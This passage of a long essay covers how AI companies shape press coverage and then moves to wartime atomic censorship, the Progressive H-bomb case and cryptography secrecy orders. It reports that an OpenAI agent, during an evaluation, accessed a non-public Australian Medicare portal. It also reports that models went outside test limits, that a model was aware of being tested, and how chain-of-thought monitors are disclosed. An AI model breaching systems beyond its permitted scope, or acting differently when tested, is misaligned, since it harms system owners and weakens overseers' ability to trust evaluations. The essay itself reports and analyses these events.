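OpenAI had no duty to talk to Hao, and it may have honestly believed that she would treat it unfairly. The refusal also didn't stop her reporting. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* notes that she spoke to OpenAI leaders, scientists and entry-level workers for the book. OpenAI mainly lost the chance to give its own account. The refusal may have had more effect on other reporters, who could see that OpenAI might refuse to talk to them too if they wrote a critical article, but there is no good evidence of how many wrote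 more gently because of it.

### Unfavourable economic research at OpenAI

AI companies also supply reporters with research. An economist at OpenAI who studies how people use ChatGPT can draw on data that no university has, so a reporter writing about AI and jobs may have no better source. If the company released only favourable studies, readers would get the wrong overall picture even if every study were accurate.

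In December 2025, four people told Wired anonymously that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's possible harm to the economy. They said this had contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and later joined METR. In a farewell message quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm."

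OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope. It said it had hired a chief economist and now studied AI's uses, benefits and effects on society (Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to staff that the company should build solutions as well as identify problems (Particle.news' *OpenAI Faces Scrutiny Over Economic Research as Departures Highlight Publishing Limits*).

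Both accounts could be true, since a team with a wider remit may publish more about benefits without anyone forbidding work on harms. Kwon's message may reflect a company's reasonable wish to fix the problems it finds, but a team expected to offer solutions also has a reason to hold back a worrying result until it has a fix.

OpenAI's reorganisation began well before Cunningham left. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led the company's AGI Readiness team, announced that OpenAI was disbanding the team and moving its economists under the new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. This supports OpenAI's claim that the change in scope was real. But Fortune (2024) reported that Brundage was among several people at OpenAI who had run into problems over research they wanted to publish, so the complaints also predate Cunningham's departure.

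Anonymous testimony is better evidence of staff unhappiness than of why a particular study was never published. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by announcing its economic studies before it starts them, as medical researchers do with clinical trials, so that outsiders could see which ones were never published.

### The delay in reporting the Medicare breach

A company can also control the news by choosing when to release it. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent searching for answers during an evaluation gained access to non-public statistics on a portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent did not reach personal health records.

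The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that OpenAI learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its training incidents after the attack on Hugging Face. The company emailed the government on 10 September, using a publicly listed address. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public about two weeks later.

The government learned what OpenAI's agent had done 84 days after it happened. OpenAI found out in August, so it knew for between 10 and 40 of those days and had failed to notice for the rest. Better monitoring would shorten the delay before discovery, while a notification rule would shorten only the delay after it.

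Altman declined to appear before an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October, so Kwon went instead and apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* quotes him saying OpenAI had wanted "to understand more of the facts" before speaking to those affected. When asked why the company hadn't gone straight to ministers, he said staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

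The two explanations don't conflict, since the first is about timing and the second is about whom OpenAI contacted. Waiting a few days for facts can be sensible, because an early warning may be wrong and cause needless alarm. The need for facts is a weak reason to wait longer, since the agency that ran the portal could have helped establish them. The second explanation also fits poorly with an email to a general inbox, which is an odd way to reach a technical counterpart. Kwon didn't defend either decision and said the response "was not good enough".

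He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. This counts in OpenAI's favour, because it could probably have hidden the breach. But OpenAI alone decided when anyone else could start asking questions. Reporters who covered OpenAI's Hugging Face report on 26 August had no way of knowing that an agent had also got into a government health portal. The delay postponed bad coverage, but there is no public evidence that OpenAI waited for that reason.

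Kwon said OpenAI now notifies people immediately, even when its information is incomplete. The company told the New South Wales government about a later hack within 48 hours. It also told the inquiry that it would welcome mandatory reporting, which the Australian government is considering. A legal deadline would make the promise of prompt notice enforceable.

### What system cards and transparency reports leave out

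The system card a developer releases with a model is usually the most detailed account reporters have of the model's risks. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the main attempt to measure how much companies disclose in system cards and elsewhere. Its third and latest edition dates from December 2025.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, worth one point each. The indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data and computing power (34), the model and its release (30), and how people use it and the effects of that use (36). Two researchers scored every indicator independently, agreed 89.4% of the time, and discussed their disagreements. Companies could then correct or add to the record, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

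IBM came first with 95, and the average was just under 41. These are the scores of the frontier developers discussed so far:

| Developer | 2024 score | 2025 score | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | The index team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Google |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | OpenAI |
| DeepSeek | Not scored | 32 | The index team |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Meta |
| Alibaba | Not scored | 26 | The index team |
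| xAI | Not scored | 14 | The index team |

The average had been 58 in 2024, but it fell partly because the test became harder. The team replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and left only nine unchanged. Other signs of decline don't depend on the indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with its documents for Gemini 2.5.

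Companies tell the public much more about what their models can do than about what might go wrong. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of capabilities, but only four, including Anthropic and OpenAI, tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Three published evidence of how well their safeguards worked. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because good capability scores attract customers, while admitting to risks may lead to lawsuits.

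Even the capability scores are hard to interpret. None of the companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests, so a reporter can't tell how impressive a score is. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts outsiders need to rerun the capability tests.

In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which covers o3, OpenAI answered "Not disclosed" on the size of its training data, the computing power and energy used in training, and the number of queries its customers send. It earned a point for its security incident procedure, in which it promised a full analysis of the cause within five business days of recovery.

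That indicator would not have covered the Medicare breach, because the index defines a security incident as an outside threat that affects the model. A separate indicator, on which OpenAI scored zero, covers people who misuse a model to cause harm. But in the Medicare case the agent broke in without anyone trying to misuse it, and none of the 100 indicators covers whether a company reports such incidents. The next edition should probably add one that does.

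The scores also measure only what companies disclose, so a high score doesn't prove good conduct. For example, a company can earn the point for a safe harbour by stating clearly that it doesn't offer one. Likewise, *Silent Updates* (2026), which scores companies on what they disclose about changes they make to models after release, warns that a low score isn't evidence of misconduct or an intent to deceive.

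The index covers the flagship models of May 2025, which are now old. More recent studies are narrower, but they give little sign of a general improvement. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 language model entries on what their developers disclosed about pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. From one release to the next in the same family, disclosure fell in 11 comparisons, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. These comparisons are rough because some of the releases were variants of a model and not full successors.

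*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) examined what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI publish about whether reading a model's reasoning reliably catches misbehaviour. The one clear advance it found was in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which reported how much seeing the model's chain of thought helps a monitor. No developer had reported this before in a standard release. The figure is directly relevant to the summer's dispute at OpenAI over new model designs. The audit relied on public documents, and it recommends that embedded evaluators repeat the work with deeper access.

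### When companies volunteer bad news

Companies sometimes disclose damaging facts that outsiders would have struggled to find. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each announced that their models had gone outside the limits of tests. OpenAI did so within a week of hearing from the outside testers. Anthropic also published its finding about Claude Mythos Preview's unstated awareness of being tested, even though the finding casts doubt on Anthropic's own results.

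It's hard to say how voluntary some of these disclosures were. Hugging Face had reported the attack on its systems before OpenAI worked out that its agents were responsible. After that, every large developer could expect questions about its own agents. A company expecting such questions may do better to publish first, because it can choose the wording and include the fixes. The public still learns something true and useful, whatever the motive.

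By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that the company was spending over US$500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents, and The Straits Times adds that the review went back to November 2025. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. Reporters can't check that claim, because only Anthropic has the full set of transcripts.

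## Press censorship and the atomic bomb project, 1941 to 1945

During the Second World War, the US government kept many military secrets out of American newspapers mainly by asking journalists not to print them. President Franklin Roosevelt created the Office of Censorship on 19 December 1941, twelve days after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. He chose Byron Price, executive news editor of the Associated Press, to run it. Michael Sweeney's *Secrets of Victory* (2001) is a history of the office based on its records and Price's private notes.

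### Compulsory at the border, voluntary at home

Price had two very different jobs. Under Roosevelt's order, reproduced in GAIC's *Executive Order 8985*, one was to censor messages crossing the US border "in his absolute discretion". Thousands of his staff opened international mail and monitored cables and telephone calls, and they could stop or cut any message.

The order gave him no such power over what Americans published at home. According to Sweeney, Attorney General Francis Biddle had told Roosevelt that the president had no power to control the press, but he warned Price that Roosevelt seemed to think he had some. Biddle later ruled that Price could take over the country's commercial radio stations, but Price chose to let broadcasters censor themselves too.

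Price issued the Code of Wartime Practices on 15 January 1942. It went through four major revisions before the war ended, according to *Secrets of Victory* (Hanyok, 2002), a review of Sweeney's book in the CIA's journal. The first press edition was five pages long. It asked editors not to publish details of troops, ships, aircraft, fortifications, war production and weather, or photographs and maps that revealed them. It also restricted reporting on the president's travels. Editors in doubt were to ask themselves whether they would want the information if they were the enemy.

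Broadcasters had a stricter code than the press, because an enemy submarine could hear a radio station immediately. In its *Code of Wartime Practices for American Broadcasters* (1942), the Office of Censorship told stations to keep complete control of their programmes "every minute of every day". They weren't supposed to put telephone callers on air, since a spy might use a call to send a coded message. Baseball announcers couldn't say that rain had stopped a game.

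Two features made the code easier for journalists to accept. It didn't cover opinions, and when a government official proposed a clause on criticism, Price's deputy, John Sorrells, refused. It also let them publish anything that an "appropriate authority" had released, meaning an official responsible for the subject. A general who wanted a story out could approve it, but he then had to answer for the decision. (Reporters in combat zones worked under separate, compulsory military censorship.)

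### Questions, violations and penalties

An editor unsure about a story could telephone, wire or write to the Press Division in Washington at any hour. The division had about 16 staff and at one point received 50 to 60 inquiries a day. It gave advice, and the editor made the decision. Price's records for April to June 1942 show that editors followed the advice every time. The *Chicago Tribune*, one of Roosevelt's fiercest critics, made the most inquiries of any newspaper, with 56 in those three months.

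Small papers caused more trouble, often because nobody there had read the code. Price recruited 40 journalists, whom he called "missionaries", to explain the code to their neighbours. In October 1942 a weekly in Tell City, Indiana, printed an interview with two survivors of the aircraft carrier *Wasp*, whose sinking the navy was still keeping secret. The local missionary contacted nearby editors. At least four daily papers knew about the story, and none reprinted it.

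Journalists broke the code thousands of times, but Sweeney found that almost all the violations came from ignorance or carelessness. No print journalist and only one broadcaster deliberately defied the code after learning its terms and the reasons for them. The record is impressive, but the files can't show how many harmless stories editors dropped on their own for fear of making a mistake.

The usual penalty was a polite, confidential letter to the editor. Even Eleanor Roosevelt's syndicate got one, after she described the weather in her newspaper column. Price could also name an offender publicly, but he did so only once, after a *Philadelphia Daily News* columnist revealed in June 1942 that the Soviet foreign minister was secretly in the country. The paper then suspended the columnist.

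Only the Justice Department could prosecute, under the Espionage Act. It seriously tried to only once, over the *Chicago Tribune*'s June 1942 report on the Battle of Midway. A government memo of 16 June in the National Security Archive shows that officials attached a copy of the press code to their review of the case. A grand jury declined to indict. Hanyok observes that the navy's efforts to punish the paper increased the risk that Japan would realise the Americans were reading its coded messages.

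Price could also use his compulsory powers to enforce the voluntary code. When a newsreel company planned to show an American tanker sinking, he threatened to refuse it an export licence, and the company cut the footage. Arthur Krock of the *New York Times* complained that the voluntary system had come to have the same force as an imposed one. He was partly right, because editors knew that compulsory censorship might follow if the code failed. But with a staff of 16, Price couldn't have forced thousands of newspapers to comply, so he depended on most editors thinking his requests were reasonable.

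Editors also watched their competitors. A Buffalo paper dropped a story about radar at the office's request, then found a similar one in its local rival, which hadn't asked the office. Its editor protested that the paper that followed the rules was "again the one that suffers". Much of Price's work was assuring editors that everyone else was holding back too.

### What officials gave in return

The bargain nearly broke down in October 1942. Hanson Baldwin, the *New York Times*'s military reporter, had come back from the Pacific knowing that the navy was concealing the loss of the *Wasp* and three cruisers. Many naval officers had told him that the secrecy protected incompetent commanders. His publisher warned Price that the paper might lead the way in breaking the censorship code.

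Price and Elmer Davis, the head of the government's war information office, took the problem to Admiral Ernest King, who led the navy and was known among reporters for disliking publicity. The navy had just announced the loss of the cruisers, and King agreed to release more bad news when he could. He kept the loss of the *Wasp* secret a little longer because he had evidence that Japan didn't know whether it had sunk. The *Times* made no further threats.

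The following month, King himself began meeting a small group of Washington correspondents at the Virginia home of his lawyer, Cornelius Bull, where he told them over beer how the war was going and what the navy planned to do next. Glen Perry of the *New York Sun*, one of the regulars, sent his editor confidential accounts, later published as *Dear Bart*. The reporters couldn't print what they heard, but it helped them judge official announcements and avoid foolish predictions. King gained a group of influential journalists who understood his decisions, at a time when he badly needed defenders. Schwamberger (2019), in a forum post that gives no sources, describes what each side gained in much the same way.

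General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, had done something similar before the United States entered the war. On 15 November 1941 he told seven correspondents that the army was secretly building up a bomber force in the Philippines that could attack Japan. He explained that publicity could ruin the plan, and nobody published it. In March 1945 he also confided to Price that Stalin had promised to join the war against Japan. The two men then wrote a note asking editors to be careful about speculating on Soviet intentions. Some journalists resented the note as an attempt to control opinion.

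The reporters probably kept the secrets partly because they supported the war and knew why a particular fact was dangerous, which made a request for silence easier to accept. The groups were also small, so officials could have traced a leak fairly easily, and whoever was responsible would have lost a valuable source. But a reporter who had learned something in confidence might hesitate to publish it even after hearing it elsewhere.

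Officials didn't always keep their side of the agreement. Sweeney concludes that Roosevelt used the rule about his travels to hide his failing health during the 1944 election campaign, and to hide visits to Lucy Rutherford, with whom he had once had an affair. The Office of Censorship refused to let New Jersey reporters write that his train had stopped near her estate.

Secrecy may also have led to deaths. In May 1945 a Japanese balloon bomb killed a woman and five children on a church outing in Oregon, during a news blackout meant to stop Japan from learning whether the balloons were arriving. Price then pressed the military to issue a public warning, but an admiral blocked it until King overruled him more than two weeks after the deaths.

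### The 1943 request about atomic subjects

Voluntary censorship was hard to apply to the Manhattan Project, the secret programme to build an atomic bomb. Newspapers and magazines had written freely about splitting the atom before the war, and by March 1943 local papers were reporting on the enormous plants the project was building near Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Pasco, Washington.

The army asked for a complete news blackout. Nathaniel Howard, who ran the Press Division, replied that this was impossible, because thousands of people worked at the sites and much of what the papers printed came from public records. He also thought that trying to enforce total silence would make reporters curious. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, had "serious reservations" about trusting its secret to a voluntary code. He rejected a draft letter to editors near the sites because it revealed too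 much.

They reached a compromise in June 1943, and on the 28th Price sent a confidential note to newspapers and radio stations throughout the country. The note, quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*, asked them not to mention "atom smashing, atomic energy, atomic fission, atomic splitting", or anything equivalent. It covered war experiments but didn't mention Tennessee or Washington. It also listed elements to avoid. The head of army intelligence had suggested hiding uranium among harmless ones, so the list included ytterbium, hafnium and rhenium.

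The note was risky because it told thousands of people that the government was interested in the military use of atomic energy. Most recipients seem not to have understood its significance. *Editor & Publisher*, a trade magazine, later wrote that the note had "sounded like Greek" but that science writers stopped discussing uranium immediately. When the Associated Press asked what the note was meant to hide, a censor would say only that the news agency would know if the projects ever came into use.

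Its wording also didn't cover peaceful uses of the atom. That October the broadcasting censors approved a radio script from the engineering company Westinghouse that described its five-storey atom smasher in Pittsburgh. They reasoned that the script concerned peacetime energy, but asked Westinghouse to cut a passage about getting fuel from uranium. Groves was furious, and one of Price's staff pointed out that the broadcast had described an excellent target for saboteurs.

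### The leaks

The note reduced coverage but didn't end it. Some of the most revealing items came from people who had never seen it or from officials authorized to release information.

| Source | What it revealed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Cleveland Press*, 13 March 1944 | A secret city at Los Alamos, New Mexico, run by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer; rumours of explosions | Groves prevented further stories and had the reporter investigated |
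| Arthur Hale, on the Mutual radio network, August 1944 | The army would split the atom and soon have a weapon; a reference to Pasco | The Office of Censorship asked for all recordings to be destroyed |
| Tom Frazier, a general in charge of Tennessee's military draft | Oak Ridge was making a secret weapon that might end the war | Frazier withdrew his consent, and most papers removed the story |
| *Minneapolis Morning Tribune* | Atomic energy would make known explosives look like popguns; new controls on uranium sales | Groves visited the paper's owner |

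In *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, applies that description to the Cleveland article. Jack Raper, who wrote the article, had heard gossip about Los Alamos on holiday. He didn't know what was being made there and repeated a rumour about a beam that could stop aircraft engines, but his article would have shown a spy where to look and which scientist to study. Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, but dropped the idea when he learned that Raper was in his sixties.

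Hale's broadcast seems at least as serious, since it told about two million listeners that the weapon was atomic. Afterwards, the military wanted to put a censor in every radio station, but the Office of Censorship talked it out of the idea. The Minneapolis item was more embarrassing, because two of the journalists involved had worked as censors under Price. They argued that an official report on uranium had given them the authority they needed.

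Groves's office eventually counted 77 published references to the project and related subjects since the June 1943 note. Jack Lockhart, by then head of the Press Division, answered that journalists had passed up thousands of opportunities to publish more. The code limited coverage well but couldn't give Groves the total silence he wanted.

Price later called the bomb the war's "best-kept single secret", according to History News Network's *The Time a Cleveland Newspaper Divulged the Manhattan Project*. The article also cites Wellerstein's view that the army's work on an atomic weapon was something of an open secret in Washington. Wellerstein thinks the project was lucky. Germany and Japan apparently did little with the clues, while the Soviet Union pieced some of them together. The Soviets also had spies inside the project, whom no agreement with newspaper editors could have stopped.

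### William Laurence and the prepared statements

Groves also needed someone to write about the bomb once the secret was out. He first wanted Lockhart, who recommended William Laurence, the science reporter of the *New York Times*. Laurence had explained atomic fission in the *Saturday Evening Post* in 1940, and the project's security officers later asked libraries to take that issue off their shelves. During the war, the Office of Censorship twice refused to approve his stories about the explosive power of uranium.

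In spring 1945 Laurence took leave from the *Times* and joined the project as its official historian. He visited the secret sites and, in August, watched the bombing of Nagasaki from a plane. No other reporter had this access. In return he worked for the people he was writing about, and they decided what he could publish.

One of Laurence's first tasks was to prepare for the Trinity test, the first atomic explosion, which took place in New Mexico on 16 July. Nobody knew how large it would be. Price had warned that the project couldn't expect to keep the news out of the papers if it blew off "one corner of the United States". Laurence wrote four statements in advance, ranging from a loud but harmless explosion to a disaster that killed many of the scientists and would have killed Laurence, who planned to be there.

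The army released a statement that blamed an exploding ammunition store. Local reporters then found witnesses, including a blind woman far from the site who had asked about the brilliant light. Groves's officers wanted to suppress these accounts, but the censors persuaded them that banning news of a routine accident would arouse suspicion. The story appeared in New Mexico and attracted little attention elsewhere. The deception worked, but the government had gone well beyond asking editors for silence and was now using the press to spread a lie. The Conversation's *How American journalists covered the first use of the atomic bomb* points out that the lie also reassured people who might have been exposed to radioactive fallout.

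The same article reports that the army tipped off the *Times*'s management on 2 August, four days before the attack on Hiroshima, so that the paper could prepare. PBS's documentary *Bombshell* says that Americans got their first impression of the bomb from press releases by Laurence, a *Times* journalist working for the War Department. This exaggerates slightly, because President Truman's announcement came first and other people had drafted it. But newspapers everywhere relied heavily on Laurence's material, since reporters had no other source who could explain the project. Wellerstein's blog, Restricted Data, describes how one of Groves's officers commented on the text of Truman's announcement and suggested thanking the press for censoring itself.

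### The Smyth Report

On 6 August the Office of Censorship lifted the ban on atomic subjects, but asked editors to keep withholding how the bomb was made and detonated. It received nearly 50 inquiries within 12 hours and cleared almost all the stories. The army and the White House wanted journalists to keep censoring themselves about the bomb after the office closed. Price refused to ask them to, and closed the office on 15 August. As Time put it, only the "how-to-make-it facts" stayed secret, and the army had to protect those itself.

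The government had already published its own account of where that boundary lay. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, usually called the Smyth Report, came out on 12 August, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Groves had commissioned it in 1944 from Henry DeWolf Smyth, a Princeton physicist who had worked on the project.

Smyth and Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, used a test with two parts. A fact first had to be useful, either because readers needed it to understand the project or because it would really help American scientists. It also had to be fairly safe to release, which it could be in any of these ways:

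- Competent scientists already knew it, or could work it out from what was known and from the fact that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs.
- A small team in a good university laboratory could discover it within about a year.

For example, the Smyth Report could explain that a reactor turns uranium into plutonium, because physicists could deduce that from published work. It also described using a gun to fire one piece of bomb material into another, which it called the obvious method. But it left out implosion, the method used in the Nagasaki bomb, in which explosives squeeze plutonium. The project had needed years and a large laboratory to make implosion work.

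The rule was sensible, since there was little point in guarding what a rival would soon find out. It also made clear to the project's scientists what they could now discuss. In his foreword, Groves warned that anyone who disclosed more without permission risked severe penalties under the Espionage Act. Smyth also had a more democratic purpose. He wrote that citizens would have to decide what to do about atomic weapons, and could decide wisely only if they were informed.

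Critics replied that the report still helped other countries, because it showed which ways of producing bomb material had worked and could save a rival years of expensive failures. The Soviet Union soon published a Russian translation. The historian Rebecca Press Schwartz argues that the rule also led readers to see the bomb as mainly the work of physicists, because physics was easier to release than chemistry or engineering. The government relied on these improvised arrangements until the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put atomic secrecy into law.

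### Reports of radiation sickness

The dispute over radiation began after the Office of Censorship had closed. In early September the Australian reporter Wilfred Burchett took a train to Hiroshima, defying the orders of General Douglas MacArthur, who commanded the occupation of Japan. A critical opinion piece in Common Dreams (2004) says he found hospital patients with fever, gangrene, purple bleeding under the skin and rapid hair loss. His report was among the first to describe radiation sickness to the outside world.

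American officials denied that radiation was killing people in this way. Groves took a group of reporters to the Trinity site to show that little radioactivity remained there, and on 12 September Laurence wrote in the *Times* that the visit contradicted Japanese claims. But low readings in New Mexico two months after a test were very little evidence of what had happened to people in Hiroshima, whom the bomb had irradiated when it exploded. Officials were largely right that lingering radiation was limited, but wrong about what was happening to the patients Burchett had described.

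Some of the denial may have been sincere, since the project's scientists had generally expected the blast and heat to kill anyone close enough to receive a fatal dose of radiation. But the government also had a reputation to protect, because many people would have likened a weapon that poisoned its survivors to poison gas.

Japanese journalists and doctors had far less freedom to argue. MacArthur's headquarters imposed a press code that September, and unlike Price's code, it was compulsory. Literary Hub's *After Hiroshima and Nagasaki* quotes Tatsuichiro Akizuki, a doctor, as saying that the code was meant to keep the peace and protect the secrets of the bomb. He added that the occupation feared people would criticize the United States if they learned how cruel the weapon had been. Security could justify withholding the bomb's design, but not descriptions of symptoms such as hair loss, which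 would not have helped anyone build a bomb.

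## Restricting dangerous research: the hydrogen bomb article, cryptography and bird flu

During the Second World War, the Office of Censorship could only ask American editors not to publish information about the atomic bomb. The US government later tried to hold back or edit work by people who had worked out something dangerous without seeing its secrets. It did this with a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, academic research on cryptography, and two studies of bird flu. Each time, officials had to consider whether someone else would soon find and publish the same thing.

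### "Born secret" and the *Progressive* case

US law treats information about nuclear weapons differently from other secrets. Normally, information is classified only if an official decides to classify it. Under the presidential order in force in 1979, officials generally couldn't classify a private researcher's own work unless the government acquired an ownership interest in it. But the Atomic Energy Act defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, plus some data on nuclear materials, unless the government has declassified it. Such information is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, so people call it "born secret" or "born classified". In *'Born Classified'*, the lawyer James Goodale (1979) explained that the government only had to show that the information fit the definition and that the publisher had reason to believe it would harm the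 United States or help a foreign country. The government didn't have to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

Howard Morland, a freelance writer, tested this rule with an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin. Morland (2005) describes himself as a nuclear weapons abolitionist. Without access to classified documents, he worked out how a hydrogen bomb operates by reading published material, visiting weapons plants and interviewing people who knew the subject. He and his editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy about the bomb protected nobody and kept citizens out of the debate.

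On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and its lawyer said it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on 8 March and got a temporary restraining order the next day.

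On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren replaced that order with a preliminary injunction, and he explained his reasons in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He accepted that prior restraint on publication is almost never constitutional. To his knowledge, no American court had restrained a publication in this way. But in 1931 the Supreme Court had suggested that a government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships in wartime, and Warren thought the article fell within that narrow exception.

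Warren first considered whether the information was already public. The magazine said that any diligent reader could find it. Hans Bethe, a leading weapons physicist, swore for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design described in the article, although the defence had used one of Bethe's articles as a source. Warren sided with Bethe, finding that although some of the facts had appeared in scattered places, nobody had published a correct description of the type of design the United States used.

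He accepted that nobody could use the article to build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, because it takes a large industry and a team of skilled scientists. But he thought it might save a medium-sized country time by helping it avoid "blind alleys". He gave the example of French physicists in the late 1930s, who left an apparently simple step out of their equation for a nuclear chain reaction, and no one noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and he took this as a sign that the basic ideas were still hard to find.

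Warren also had to explain how his case differed from that of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War that the Supreme Court had let two newspapers publish in 1971. That history covered events at least three years old, and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. No statute had specifically prohibited its publication, whereas the Atomic Energy Act prohibited disclosing Restricted Data.

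The judge finally decided the matter by comparing the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but that could be corrected later, while wrongly allowing it might help cause a nuclear war, which could not. He also saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

The argument about irreversible mistakes has some force, but it would justify stopping almost anything with a tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe. Its strength depends on the likelihood of catastrophe, which Warren never estimated. The comparison with troopships is also strained, because an enemy can use a sailing date within days, while a country that read Morland's article would still need years of work. And the technical details did matter to the debate Morland wanted to start, since he could hardly prove that an amateur could find the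 secret without saying what he had found.

Warren tried to avoid the confrontation by offering to appoint five mediators, including two weapons scientists and two people from the media, to discuss the specific deletions. The parties didn't agree, so the injunction took effect. The Federation of American Scientists, which had asked both sides to settle, suggested that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, would raise the same problem.

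### How the hydrogen bomb secret got out

The injunction covered only the article's short technical portions. According to one affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic idea took up just eleven lines of the passages the government wanted removed. The scientists who signed the affidavit thought an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could work out the idea from public sources.

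Reporters soon tested that claim. Joe Manning of the *Milwaukee Sentinel* spent a week in public libraries and wrote his own article about thermonuclear weapons. Knoll said in a talk recorded by MPR (1979) that he had known nothing about it until it appeared. The magazine's lawyers submitted Manning's article to the appeals court as evidence, but the injunction barred Knoll from telling the public whether it was accurate. In May a researcher found a detailed weapons report, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, but Warren kept the injunction in place.

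A letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, ended the dispute. He had pieced together a description of the bomb and sent it to a senator and several newspapers. The government got a restraining order against Berkeley's student paper, but on Sunday 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed the whole letter. The *Harvard Crimson* reported that the Justice Department gave up both cases the next day. The department left open the possibility of prosecuting someone for violating the court orders.

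The government had held back a few technical passages for 192 days, from 9 March to 17 September. Morland notes that his article appeared unaltered in the November issue, six months late. Independent discovery had defeated the restriction, although the publicity helped. Hansen and Manning both knew there was a secret worth looking for, and had learned roughly where to look from the government's lawsuit.

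There is no public evidence that any country used the article to build a bomb, which makes Warren's prediction of "direct, immediate and irreparable damage" look overconfident. He may still have been right about the risk, because a government that had used the article would be unlikely to say so.

Because the government dropped the case, the appeals court never ruled on whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from birth, and the rule remains in the Atomic Energy Act. The Department of Energy has since shown more restraint at least once. The Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) describes how the department objected to parts of a physicist's memoir about the bomb but did not try to stop its publication. A newspaper reported the dispute, and the book went to the top of Amazon's lists for physics and military technology.

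### Warnings and secrecy orders in cryptography

Governments had long had cryptography, the science of codes, almost entirely to themselves. In 1976 two Stanford researchers, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, feared that the publication would lead foreign governments to adopt codes it couldn't break, or to learn that their existing codes were weak.

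In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee who gave only his home address, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society that was about to hold a symposium on cryptography. He warned that the speakers and the institute might face prosecution under arms export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Mitchel Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the symposium went ahead and that the government took no action. Faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them legally.

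A Senate committee later concluded that Meyer had acted on his own. That may well be true, but the speakers couldn't have known it, and the law he cited was vague enough to make the threat credible. Export rules covered even unclassified technical data on code devices, and some officials regarded publishing in the United States as a form of export.

The government's other power over cryptographers came from patent law. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office must keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believes that disclosing it would harm national security. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*, a 1980 report by the House Committee on Government Operations, found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate.

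George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received one of these orders about six months after his university applied for a patent on his encryption device in October 1977. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked to anyone except federal agents. The order contained no reason, end date or information about how to appeal.

*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) encloses the text of an order, probably the one Davida received. The order required the recipient to warn anyone who had already seen the invention to keep it secret. But if that person was a foreigner, the recipient was to say nothing and send the person's name and address to the Patent Office. These instructions would have been awkward for a professor who had discussed his work with foreign colleagues.

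Officials lifted Davida's order in June 1978 after his university protested and the press reported on it. Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the order a bureaucratic error by middle managers, since the material had already been published. He set up a board of senior staff to review future requests. But he personally approved another order, on a voice scrambler that some inventors in Seattle hoped to sell cheaply, even though his reviewers disagreed about it. He said the agency should "err on the side of national security" when it was uncertain.

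| What officials held back | Authority | How long | Had others already published it? |
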